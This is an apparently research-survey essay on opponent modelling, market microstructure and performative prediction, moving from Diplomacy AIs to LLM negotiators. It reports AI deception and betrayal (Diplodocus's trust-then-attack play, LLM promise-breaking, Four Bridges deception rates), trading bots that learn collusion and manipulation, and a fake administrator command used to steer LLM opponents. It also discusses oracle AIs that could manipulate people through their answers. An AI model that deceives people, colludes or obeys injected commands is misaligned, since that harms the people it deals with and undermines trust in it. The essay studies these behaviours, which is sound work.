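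Suppose the first player has drifted to 51% heads while the others are still at 50%. Both options give the first player the same payoff, so it gains nothing by going back. Staying at 51% might even be correct. In a second game, where the third player cares slightly more about one outcome than the other, the only equilibrium has the first player at 51%. The first player's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule that finds the equilibrium in the second game must also stay at 51% in the first. The same argument applies to the other two players. Because no player corrects its drift, some small deviations grow instead of dying out.

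This seems to show that a player needs to know something about what the others want, but a player whose rule includes random experiments can do without this knowledge.

### A learner that does not know it has an opponent

*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) describes such a rule for a player who sees only its own payoffs. The player chooses among its options with fixed probabilities for a day, but occasionally ignores those probabilities and picks an option at random. At the end of the day, it compares its usual payoff with what each option earned in the random picks. If any option did better by more than a set margin, the player draws a new set of probabilities at random. Otherwise it keeps the old set.

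If both players in any finite two-player game follow this rule with suitable settings, their policies will, after enough time, almost always be close to an equilibrium. The players tend to leave bad combinations of hats quickly and stay with good ones for a long time. Germano and Lugosi extended the method to games with more players. Hart and Mas-Colell found in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that random experimentation and some memory can also be enough. If a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, remembering the last two rounds is sufficient.

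So a player can reach an equilibrium without knowing that anyone else exists, let alone how they see it. But the method relies on trying actions at random, and a Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on one turn, far too many to search that way. It is also guaranteed to work only if everyone follows a suitable rule, and human opponents won't.

### When the opponent would have acted differently

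A more important problem for Diplomacy is that regret compares a player's score with what another option would have earned against the same opponent moves, although the opponent might have responded differently to that option.

In the earlier support example, an attack with English help was worth 2 to France if France kept its promise and 3 if it didn't. Suppose England helps ten times and France keeps its word each time, for a total of 20. If France had broken every promise, England would soon have stopped helping, but ordinary regret is calculated as if the help would have continued. That puts the alternative at 30 and France's regret at 10.

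*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) avoids this mistake by using policy regret, which compares a player's results with those the best fixed policy would have achieved, given the responses it would have provoked. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) develops a version in which the comparison policy can change over time.

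The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the difference between ordinary regret and the new measure. Each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if they both cooperate. Two players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, get 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat still has high ordinary regret, which is calculated as if the other player would have kept cooperating after a defection. Its regret is low under the new measure, which takes into account that the other player would have retaliated.

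No learner can keep this kind of regret low against every possible opponent. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that players behave similarly after similar histories, so that what a learner finds out in one situation is useful in the next.

The learner still doesn't have to represent anyone's opinion of it. It needs to predict how others will respond to its policy, and past responses might be enough. But if it considers only its own payoffs, a better-informed opponent can take advantage of it. Hartline describes how an opponent who understands a learner like Hedge can steer it and gain more than by announcing a fixed policy and letting the learner choose its best response. Low swap regret protects a learner from this.

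### What happened in Diplomacy

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, which learns through self-play without human data. On each turn, DORA considers a limited set of promising orders for every player and approximates an equilibrium among them using a method similar to Hedge. It then trains its networks on the results.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top players, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is the harder side. Adjusted for luck, its overall average was 78%. But another program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of their games.

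In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA against six copies of SearchBot, a program trained on human games, scored 11%, less than an equal share (14.3%). One SearchBot against six DORAs scored only 1.1%. The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random seed. One copy of either version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other, so even programs trained in the same way had learned incompatible habits, perhaps about which ally should attack and which should support.

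Diplodocus avoided much of this problem by staying close to human play. After a long search, its planner gives each option a probability proportional to

*τ* × exp(*Q* / *λ*),

where *τ* is the option's probability under the anchor policy, *Q* is its average value in the search, and *λ* sets how closely the player sticks to human habits.

Suppose people in France's position attack 10% of the time and otherwise hold, and that attacking is worth 0.20 and holding 0.18. With *λ* = 0.1, France attacks about 12% of the time. With *λ* = 0.01, it attacks 45% of the time, and with *λ* = 0.0001 practically always. Diplodocus usually assumed that the other players thought its *λ* was equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, but it played with 0.0001. In this example, the other players would expect an attack about 64% of the time, while Diplodocus would almost always attack.

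In the tournament described earlier, Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus, along with DORA and a program called BRBot. BRBot predicted that the other players would play like the people in its training games, and looked for the best response. It didn't model what they expected of it. Each program played 50 games, each against six people. The researchers also tested the programs in games among bots.

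| Program | How it predicts the other players | Average against people | Average among bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | From self-play alone | 13% | 13% |
| BRBot | From human games | 23% | 18% |
| Diplodocus-Low | From human games, and as responding to what they expect of it | 26% | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | The same, but trained to stay closer to human play | 27% | 28% |

DORA came 32nd among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Its score was close to an equal share, so it was roughly average here. However, the experts who reviewed its games thought it was weak.

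DORA's planner included a policy for its own side that the other players responded to, which is a simple model of how they saw it. But DORA had learned this model from copies of itself, and the model was wrong about people. BRBot had no such model and scored 10 points more. Against people, predicting their moves accurately seems to have mattered more than representing what they expected.

Diplodocus's lead over BRBot in the tournament is too small to show that its model of others' expectations helped, since the standard errors are about 4 points. In the test among bots, the lead is clear, with standard errors of about 1 point. But five of the eight bots planned in much the same way as Diplodocus, so its assumptions about them were unusually accurate.

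The experts' comments suggest that DORA didn't account for how other players would react to its moves. One said that it didn't account for vindictiveness, describing a game in which DORA played Turkey and kept expecting Russia not to attack. Another said that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it.

### Making friends without messages

In 2020, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* listed signalling through orders alone as an open problem for AI. Two years later, Diplodocus seemed to be doing this, according to Markus Zijlstra, the expert who worked on Cicero.

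Zijlstra describes a game in Dharna and colleagues' collection in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres, which players often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which Zijlstra read as a sign that it wanted to work with him, and repeatedly supported his units where this had no tactical purpose. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

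Diplodocus searched only one turn ahead and made a new plan each turn, so it may not have planned to win Zijlstra's trust and then betray it, as a person making the same moves probably would have. It could have supported Austria because people in similar positions do so, or because such moves had led to good results in training. Once Austria was exposed, attacking became the better move. The supports may have worked by changing what Zijlstra believed, without Diplodocus representing his beliefs.

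BRBot's signals show what can go wrong when a program makes friendly moves without tracking how people read them. One expert wrote that it signalled to every other power, which is no better than signalling to none, and that it still attacked when it had the chance. Two experts praised Diplodocus-Low's signals, while the third thought many of its supports were meaningless. Each expert reviewed a different set of seven games per program.

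### Influencing how an opponent learns

Opponent shaping goes further by trying to influence what the opponent will learn. In an ordinary learning method, each player adjusts its policy as if the other's policy were fixed. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the parameters of the two policies, the first player changes *θ*₁ to increase its expected score, *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, instead increases

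*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂),

where Δ*θ*₂ is the opponent's predicted next adjustment. This adjustment depends on how the first player behaves, so LOLA can favour behaviour that teaches the opponent to cooperate. It has to know or estimate what the opponent wants, which uncoupled rules can't use.

Dharna and colleagues report that ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma kept defecting, while LOLA learners discovered tit-for-tat. LOLA's creators had not expected this.

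M-FOS, or Model-Free Opponent Shaping, has no explicit model of the opponent. It treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game and learns by trial and error which behaviour scores best over that game. It learned a form of extortion that theorists first described in 2012. The extortioner plays so that whenever the opponent gains something over mutual defection, the extortioner gains several times as much. The opponent still does best by cooperating, because otherwise both lose.

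A program can therefore shape what others learn about it without a built-in model of them. But training M-FOS requires opponents that start learning from scratch many times. This is easy to arrange with simulated opponents, whereas a Diplomacy player who has betrayed an ally can't start again with the same person.

### Could a network contain a model that nobody built?

M-FOS has no module that predicts its opponent, but its network could still have learned to make such predictions. The same is true of the networks in Diplodocus. If a network playing France has learned to stay out of the English Channel when England is nervous, it may represent England's nervousness, or it may only have learned which positions call for caution. The moves could be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell the difference.

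Researchers could first try to read England's belief about France out of the network. They would collect many positions, ask England's players how likely they thought a French move into the Channel was, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the answers from the network's internal activity. A successful probe might only have found something that usually goes with the belief, such as a French fleet nearby, so the researchers would also need positions in which the fleet is close but England trusts France.

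They would also have to separate England's expectations from its likely orders. Suppose England is sure that France will enter the Channel but has no fleet close enough to stop it. A network with only a first-order prediction would represent that England won't defend the Channel, while one with a second-order belief would also represent that England expects the attack.

The second step is to alter the activity the probe has identified and see whether play changes. If the researchers make the network represent England as trusting, without changing the board, France should become more willing to attack England by surprise. Its plans against Turkey should stay much the same. If nothing changes, the network contains the information but doesn't use it to choose its moves.

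Researchers have applied this method to simpler games. Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the discs from the network's internal state, and when they altered that state, the predicted moves changed to match. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that the network's representation of the discs was simpler when described as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, than as black or white. The network had learned something close to knowledge of the seat without anyone building it in.

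A network can also learn to represent what it is going to do. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a program that had learned by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They found representations of the routes the program would take, and could change its route by altering those representations. Sokoban has no other players, so the result shows that the program models its own future actions, but not that it models how anyone sees them.

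In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues gave a language model short stories about two characters who might not see each other's actions. They changed the model's answers about what a character believed by transferring internal activity from one version of a story to another. However, these beliefs were all about objects in the story, not about the model itself.

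Meta's papers on DORA, Diplodocus and Cicero report scores and how well the programs predicted people's orders, but no experiments of this kind. Cicero would be convenient to test because its planner already calculated what each opponent expected it to do. Researchers could check whether a probe can recover those expectations from the language model, which never received them, and whether altering them changes what Cicero writes.

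## What happens when a forecast or a trade changes what others do?

A Diplomacy program may learn which moves bring support without representing what other players think of it. The game is too complicated for anyone to calculate what such a program misses, but two economic models are simple enough to allow that calculation. In one, a trader's orders change the price the trader pays. In the other, a published forecast of a bank run makes the run more likely.

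### A trader whose orders move the price

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market with three kinds of participants. An insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of its value. Market makers set the price and take the other side of every trade. They see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell whether a large purchase comes from the insider or from noise traders.

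A large total suggests that the insider is buying, so the market makers raise the price. Suppose they start from a price of *p*₀ and add λ for every share in the total. (This λ is a price coefficient, unrelated to the λ in Diplodocus's planner.) If the insider orders *x* shares and the noise traders order *u*, the price is

*p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*).

The noise orders average zero, so the insider expects to pay *p*₀ + λ*x* per share. If the asset is worth *v*, the expected profit is

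*x* × (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*).

Each extra share raises the price of all the others, so beyond some point a larger order earns less. The best order is the one at which *v* − *p*₀ − 2λ*x* = 0, which gives

*x* = β(*v* − *p*₀), with β = 1/(2λ).

The market makers compete with one another, so they make no profit on average, and the price equals their best estimate of the asset's value given the total order. Let Σ be the variance of the asset's value and σ the standard deviation of the noise orders. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate rises in a straight line with the total order. Its slope is the covariance of the value and the total order, divided by the variance of the total order:

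λ = βΣ / (β²Σ + σ²).

Replacing β with 1/(2λ) and simplifying gives λ²σ² = Σ/4, so

λ = √Σ / (2σ).

With Σ = 4 and σ = 10, λ is 0.1 and β is 5. If the starting price is 50 and the insider knows the asset is worth 52, the insider should order 10 shares, which raises the expected price to 51 and leaves a profit of 1 per share. An insider who is wrong about λ earns less.

| What the insider thinks λ is | Order | Expected price | Expected profit |
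|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 52 | 0 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 10 | 51 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 50.5 | 7.5 |

An insider who thought that orders had no effect on the price would want to buy without limit.

The correct λ depends on what the market makers believe about the insider. They set it at 0.1 because they expect an insider with a β of 5, although, as Kyle points out, they never observe the insider's strategy. If there were twice as much noise trading, which Kyle calls "camouflage", they would read less into each order and halve λ, and the insider could trade twice as much and earn twice the profit. The insider can choose the best order without following this reasoning, because λ captures everything about the market makers' view of the insider that affects the choice.

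The insider wouldn't gain by trying to change how the market makers respond, either. If the insider could commit in advance to a β of 2.5 or 10, and the market makers knew it, the market makers would lower λ to 0.08 in both cases, but the insider's average profit would fall from 10 to 8. The insider therefore loses nothing by treating λ as fixed.

Monteiro and Tourky (2026) settled a long-open question in *The One-Period Gaussian Kyle Model Has Exactly One Equilibrium* by proving that Kyle's equilibrium is the only one, so it is clear which equilibrium to expect. In Diplomacy, by contrast, two versions of DORA trained in the same way learned habits that didn't work together.

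### Learning the price reaction by trading

An insider who doesn't know λ can estimate it by comparing past orders with the price changes that followed. In the example, the insider typically orders about 10 shares, and noise trading typically moves the price by about 1. After 100 auctions, the estimate of λ would typically be off by about 0.01, which reduces the insider's profit by only about 1%.

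Programs can also learn to trade well without estimating λ. In *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model*, Friedrich and Teichmann (2020) alternately trained one neural network as the insider and another as the market maker. The insider network's only input was the asset's value, but its profits during training depended on the prices set by the other network, so the price reaction still shaped its orders. Even when the insider started with random orders, the two networks reached Kyle's equilibrium within eight rounds.

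*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market in which doubling the size of an order less than doubles its effect on the price. A trader can exploit this, for example by pushing the price up with many small purchases and then selling in a few large orders. A program that learned by trial and error found profitable strategies of this kind without a model of how its trades moved the price.

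Trial and error was compared with a model-based method that knew the correct form of the price reaction and only had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. At medium volatility, trial and error did better because the model-based method's estimates were noisy. At low volatility, the estimates were accurate and the model-based method did better. At high volatility, neither method found a way to profit.

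Learning from results is less reliable when the other side is learning too. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), a program found the equilibrium strategy when its opponent always played that strategy. When both programs learned at once, they moved away from the equilibrium, even if they had started there.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts several informed trading programs into an extended version of Kyle's market. The programs learned by trial and error, stored only the last period's price and asset value, and couldn't communicate. They still earned more than they would have by competing, because they all learned to trade cautiously.

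In markets with little noise and prices that were slow to reflect the asset's value, the trading programs learned to punish one another. If the price moved far from its usual level, which suggested that someone had traded too much, they all traded aggressively for a while, and everyone's profits fell. This threat kept each program cautious, although none had a built-in model of what the others expected.

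In noisier markets, the trading programs became cautious because they underestimated aggressive strategies. Aggressive orders have more variable results, so they are more likely to do very badly by chance. When that happened, a program stopped using the strategy and never got the results that would have corrected its low estimate. If a strategy did well by luck, the program kept using it, and later results corrected the estimate. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". The programs made more money because they all made the same mistake, but their estimates of how the market would respond to orders they no longer tried were still wrong.

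### A forecast that causes what it predicts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a story about a bank run (*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2009). Depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can make a sound bank fail.

Suppose a forecaster covers many similar banks and publishes the probability *p* that any one of them will have a run in the next year. Depositors read the forecast, and the true chance becomes

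0.2 + 0.7*p*.

Without a forecast, 20% of the banks have runs. The forecaster sees this in the historical data and publishes 0.2, which raises the true chance to 0.34. The next year, the forecaster refits to the new data and publishes 0.34, which raises the chance to 0.438. Publishing 0.438 raises it to 0.507, and so on. The forecasts approach 2/3, where the forecast and the true chance are equal because 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 2/3.

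The forecasts can become accurate even if the forecaster has no model of the depositors, doesn't know that anyone reads the forecasts, and attributes the rise to a weakening economy. But each refit reduces the remaining distance to 2/3 by only 30%, so it takes 11 refits to get within one percentage point.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data its use produces would not change it, as with the forecast of 2/3.

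Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting approaches a single stable point if the outcomes don't react too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved. For the bank forecasts, which are fitted by minimising squared error, this means the slope must be less than 1, and here it is 0.7.

### When people react too strongly

If depositors react more strongly, the true chance might be 1.5*p* − 0.2, limited to the range 0 to 1. A forecast of 0.4 would still be exactly right. But if the forecaster starts at 0.45, the next forecasts are 0.475, 0.513 and 0.569, and the seventh refit reaches 1. If it starts at 0.35, the forecasts fall to 0. Whether the first forecast is slightly above or below 0.4 therefore determines whether every bank has a run or none does. The final forecast is accurate either way, so checking its accuracy would not reveal that a slightly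 lower first forecast would have prevented the runs.

A forecast may also make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose drivers avoid a side road when an app predicts a traffic jam there, so that a forecast of *p* makes the chance of a jam 1.2 − 1.5*p*, again kept between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.4, the app publishes 0.6, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.075, and then alternates between 1 and 0, with every forecast wrong from then on.

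*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that refitting converges in a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. If the traffic app fits each new forecast to the last two rounds together, the swings shrink and the forecasts approach the correct value, 0.48. Using older data wouldn't fix the bank forecasts with a slope of 1.5, because it would only slow their drift towards 0 or 1.

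### Accurate forecasts can be harmful

In the original bank example, refitting makes the forecast accurate, but it also raises the share of banks with runs from 20% to 67%. If the forecaster had published nothing, 47 of every 100 banks would have avoided a run.

A forecaster that understood this influence might do less harm, depending on its goal. Suppose its only goal is a low mean squared error, the average of (outcome − forecast)², where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0.

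| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 2/3 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |

Announcing that every bank is certain to have a run gives the lowest error, because it makes runs so common that the outcomes become easy to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively optimal, which means only that it has the lowest error once its own effects are included. The stable forecast of 2/3 has a higher error than either extreme, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems the only stable point has the highest error of all.

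A forecaster that doesn't understand depositors could also discover the advantage of announcing that a run is certain, by trying different forecasts and repeating those that scored well. Whether a system's forecast ends up at 2/3 or 1 therefore depends partly on how the system learns. Refitting to the latest data leads to 2/3, while searching for the forecast with the best score leads to 1.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

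Such results worry people who hope to use AI safely as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Steve Byrnes proposed one in his 2019 forum post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. It would learn by predicting missing pieces of data, such as text from the internet, and its model of the world would give no special status to the system itself or to the effects of its answers.

By this definition, the insider in Kyle's market is self-aware, because it has to distinguish its own orders from everyone else's. Cicero was also self-aware, because its planner treated one power as its own, but the forecaster that refits to each year's data is not.

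Users would have to question the oracle indirectly, since it wouldn't know that it had an output. To find a cure for cancer, they might have it search for the most plausible future in which someone discovers one within ten years, then read how the discovery happened. Byrnes imagines that the cure makes the news and the oracle later reads about an AI on a supercomputer in Mexico. It could learn a lot about this AI, perhaps even from its source code, without realizing that it was reading about itself. To keep the oracle from reasoning about its own answers, users could next ask for a cure discovered by people with no access to AI oracles.

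Byrnes argues that a system can manipulate people through its answers only if it knows both what it is doing and what effects this has. Keeping it from learning about the effects would be very hard, so he proposes removing its knowledge of what it is doing. He accepts that this seems incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions.

The main objection, from a commenter on the post, is that nobody knows how to build a self-unaware system or how to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. Training rewards accurate prediction, and a system that affects the world can often predict it better if it accounts for its own effects. Byrnes had presented his proposal as preliminary brainstorming, and he conceded that one of his main examples might not be self-unaware.

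Another commenter questioned whether self-ignorance would be enough, since evolution has no concept of itself but has produced organisms that are very good at surviving and spreading. The bank example gives this objection limited support, because the refitting forecaster causes runs without intending to influence anyone.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, explored this problem in a story about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. An engineer in the story argues that if the machine takes its own prediction into account, the probability of an event, given that the machine predicts it, "just has to be one". Any prediction could then seem to confirm itself.

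In the forum post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that the machine wouldn't reason like this by default. It might know that a machine called the Predict-O-Matic exists, but it would treat that machine like any other object. It also couldn't use its own prediction as evidence before making it.

Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He argued that if the training data force a system to model itself, it would need machinery both for making predictions and for representing how the Predict-O-Matic makes them. Training tends to favour simpler models, and using the same machinery for both would be simpler, so Hubinger expects the system to identify with its model of itself. John_Maxwell answered that a system can be good at predicting its own outputs without recognising them as its own. Neither offered an experiment to test what training tends to produce.

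Demski's comments suggest that self-fulfilling forecasts don't depend on who is right. Suppose someone often asks the machine to predict what they will do, and tends to follow the answer. This makes their behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the new pattern and predicts it more confidently, and the person becomes more regular still. Together they arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without either aiming for one, much as the forecaster and the depositors arrived at 2/3.

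One way to prevent this is to train a system only on old data and then stop its learning, as Lukas Finnveden noted in the same discussion. The bank forecaster would then publish 20% every year and never move towards 2/3, but the true chance would be 34%, so its forecasts would be 14 points too low.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes discuss a related method. The oracle learns only from cases in which its prediction stayed hidden until the outcome was known, so it learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. This method would also give 20% for the bank run.

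The method can fail if there are several oracles. Suppose two companies each have one, and each oracle makes its forecast on the assumption that depositors will read the other's forecast but not its own. If the first oracle predicts that the second will publish 0.2, it forecasts 0.34. If the second predicts that 0.34, it forecasts 0.438. If this continues, both forecasts converge to 2/3 before either is published.

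Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it exists, because it would have no reason to influence the world. But they don't know how to train one. Removing particular facts from a system is difficult and may make it less capable. The system might also work out that it exists from a fact as simple as that machines can make predictions.

### When does a system have to foresee its own influence?

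A solver can learn people's reactions from feedback instead of predicting them in advance if similar cases come up often, the reactions are moderate and stable, and early mistakes do little harm. The insider who trades in 100 auctions can learn λ, and a navigation app can learn how drivers respond to its routes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) estimates that traffic settles into a new pattern within hours of a change in the app's advice, so the app could refit every day.

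Loan applicants may take years to work out how a bank's new model judges them, and the bank may wait years more to see who defaults. If each round took three years, 11 refits would take 33 years. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when people react slowly and the system can learn only from real cases. A good simulation of people's reactions would avoid the wait, but building one requires understanding those reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues also know of no real-world dataset made by deploying different models and recording how people respond, so experiments in this field rely on assumed reactions.

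Forecasts can also make it harder to learn. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, the people in a forecasting system's data behave as it predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so its forecasts look accurate in the data but fail for everyone else.

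A single important event may provide no useful feedback. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 20% chance of a run on the country's largest bank, and the true chance becomes 34%. Whether or not a run follows, that one outcome can't show whether the forecast was too low. Telling 20% from 34% with any confidence would take dozens of similar cases. A forecaster who knew that the slope was 0.7 could calculate the accurate public forecast in advance, as 0.2/(1 − 0.7), or 2/3. The forecaster could also see that publishing that forecast would more than triple the risk, and advise against it.

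When the stakes are high, learning from feedback is a bad idea even if cases are common. The forecaster covering many banks eventually becomes accurate, but only by causing runs and learning from them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes judging a predictive system by how strongly its predictions change the world and how serious those changes are. A weak effect on bank runs may do more harm than a strong effect on which film someone watches.

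Reactions can also change faster than a system can learn them. Suppose that after a false alarm, depositors pay less attention and the slope drops from 0.7 to 0.3. The accurate forecast is now 29%, but a forecaster relying on last year's data still publishes 67%, which makes the true chance 40%. If depositors' trust keeps changing, the forecasts will always lag. A forecaster that could tell how much a false alarm had damaged its reputation could adjust at once. Diplomacy players face the same problem after a betrayal.

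In these cases, someone has to predict how people will react to a forecast before it goes out. The system's operators could do this instead of the system, then decide what to publish, just as Cicero's developers used information about Cicero that Cicero didn't have. This works only if the operators understand how people will react and have time to check each forecast.

If the system has to do it alone, it must represent that people will read its forecast and how much they will trust it, and so model how it is seen. As with Cicero, the model needn't include that the system is a program, but what readers take it to be may matter a great deal. Suppose the system estimates a slope of 0.7 from a central bank's past forecasts, but depositors give less weight to a forecast from an AI, so the real slope is 0.3. The system would then publish 67% when the accurate forecast was 29%.

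## What changes when the player is a language model that knows it is an AI?

Cicero learned to write messages by training on games between people, and no part of it represented the fact that it was a program. General-purpose language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini learn from a far wider range of text, including a great deal about AI systems, and can usually identify themselves as AI. They can play Diplomacy without any training on the game. They can also put into words their estimate of what an opponent expects of them, which Cicero's planner could express only as probabilities of moves.

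A model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it chooses a move, and the reasoning it does use may not help it win more games. There is good evidence that models write out second-order reasoning, some evidence that they use it to choose their moves, and very little evidence that it improves their results.

### One model in place of many parts

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness, a program that connects any language model to the full-press game. On each turn, the harness gives the model a written description of the board. The entry for Venice might begin "Held by Italy (You)" and then list nearby units and the shortest routes to other supply centres. The harness also gives the model the legal orders, earlier moves, its goals, its private diary, and its rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. The model exchanges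 messages with the other powers, updates its ratings and writes its orders.

The model learns which power it is playing from the word "You", as DipNet did from the label "France". But the ratings record only what the model thinks of the other players. It has to infer what they think of it from their messages and moves. The harness doesn't require it to, whereas Cicero's planner calculated this every turn.

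The harness also has nothing like Cicero's intents or filters. The same model writes the messages and the orders, and no separate check makes them agree. If the model promises England support and then orders an attack on England, it may have lied, changed its plan or lost track of the promise.

### Playing Diplomacy without training

In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The games ended in 1925. A model's score was the number of years it survived plus the number of centres it held, with a bonus for winning early, so surviving to the end with 12 centres was worth 25 + 12 = 37. OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6, and the weakest model, Gemma-3-12b, 29.4. Models with higher ratings in Chatbot Arena, which compares models by users' preferences, tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.65).

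Much of the weak play was unrelated to negotiation. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and smaller models often left their units standing still. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions to demand attacks, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten.

The other powers rated o3 more warmly than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3 gained little from this because it was reluctant to attack its friends, so they had both models play without messages. Without them, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1. This fits their suspicion, but Kimi-K2 may have depended more on its own messages than o3 did.

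They also used GPT-4o to find promises in four models' messages and check them against the next orders, over eight games per model. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | Stay neutral | Don't attack or help defend | Attack together | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
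| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models were starting to understand how much a promise restricts a player, because they mostly kept the ones that limited them least. Mistakes may explain part of the pattern, since the models often got support orders wrong. Keeping a promise of support takes a matching order, while a player can stay neutral by doing nothing. The only check on GPT-4o's judgments compared them with its own judgments at different settings, so the percentages are rough.

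One experiment exploited the fact that the opponents were language models. Turkey was every other power's enemy and had one round of messages to improve their opinions of it. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to use a particular method, such as reason, an apology or a lie. In one version, the method was a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey. The command changed opinions about as often as the best ordinary method, but shifted ratings of Turkey more than twice as far.

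A person would probably have dismissed the command. It worked because Mistral-Small, which played all the other powers, tends to follow text that looks like an instruction. In this case, knowing that a player is a language model can help an attacker exploit this weakness and help the player guard against it. But the researchers supplied the trick, so the result does not show that Turkey's model would have worked it out from its knowledge of language models.

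The developers' launch post, Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy*, says o3 lied and backstabbed its way to victory, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when losing. These differences should not be treated as lasting traits of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The company that made a model was a poor guide to whether it would lie in *Four Bridges* (2026), an experiment in which one agent knows more than three others about which rooms are safe. The informed agent deceived the others in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra, but other GPT models did so in up to 90%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in every run, while another Claude model did so in only 59%.

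### Do they negotiate like people?

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models write. They used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more centres that year, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24.

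This doesn't show that the tactics work, because people write more to allies with whom they are already doing well, and longer messages contained more of every tactic. Cicero's developers tried to avoid the same problem with the value filter. Winners still used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres, but that comparison doesn't account for differences in trust between players whose positions look equal.

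Li and colleagues then had three fairly small models write the next reply in 1,000 human conversations. All three differed noticeably from people, especially in how they shared personal opinions and offered reassurance. Training the models on 18,420 messages that people had sent before gaining centres brought their style closer to people's. The researchers did not test whether the trained models won more games. This training also moves a model back towards Cicero's approach of imitating people.

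### A nuclear crisis between models

Diplomacy transcripts show second-order reasoning only when a model happens to write it down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) asked models for it directly. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which gave 21 games and 329 turns.

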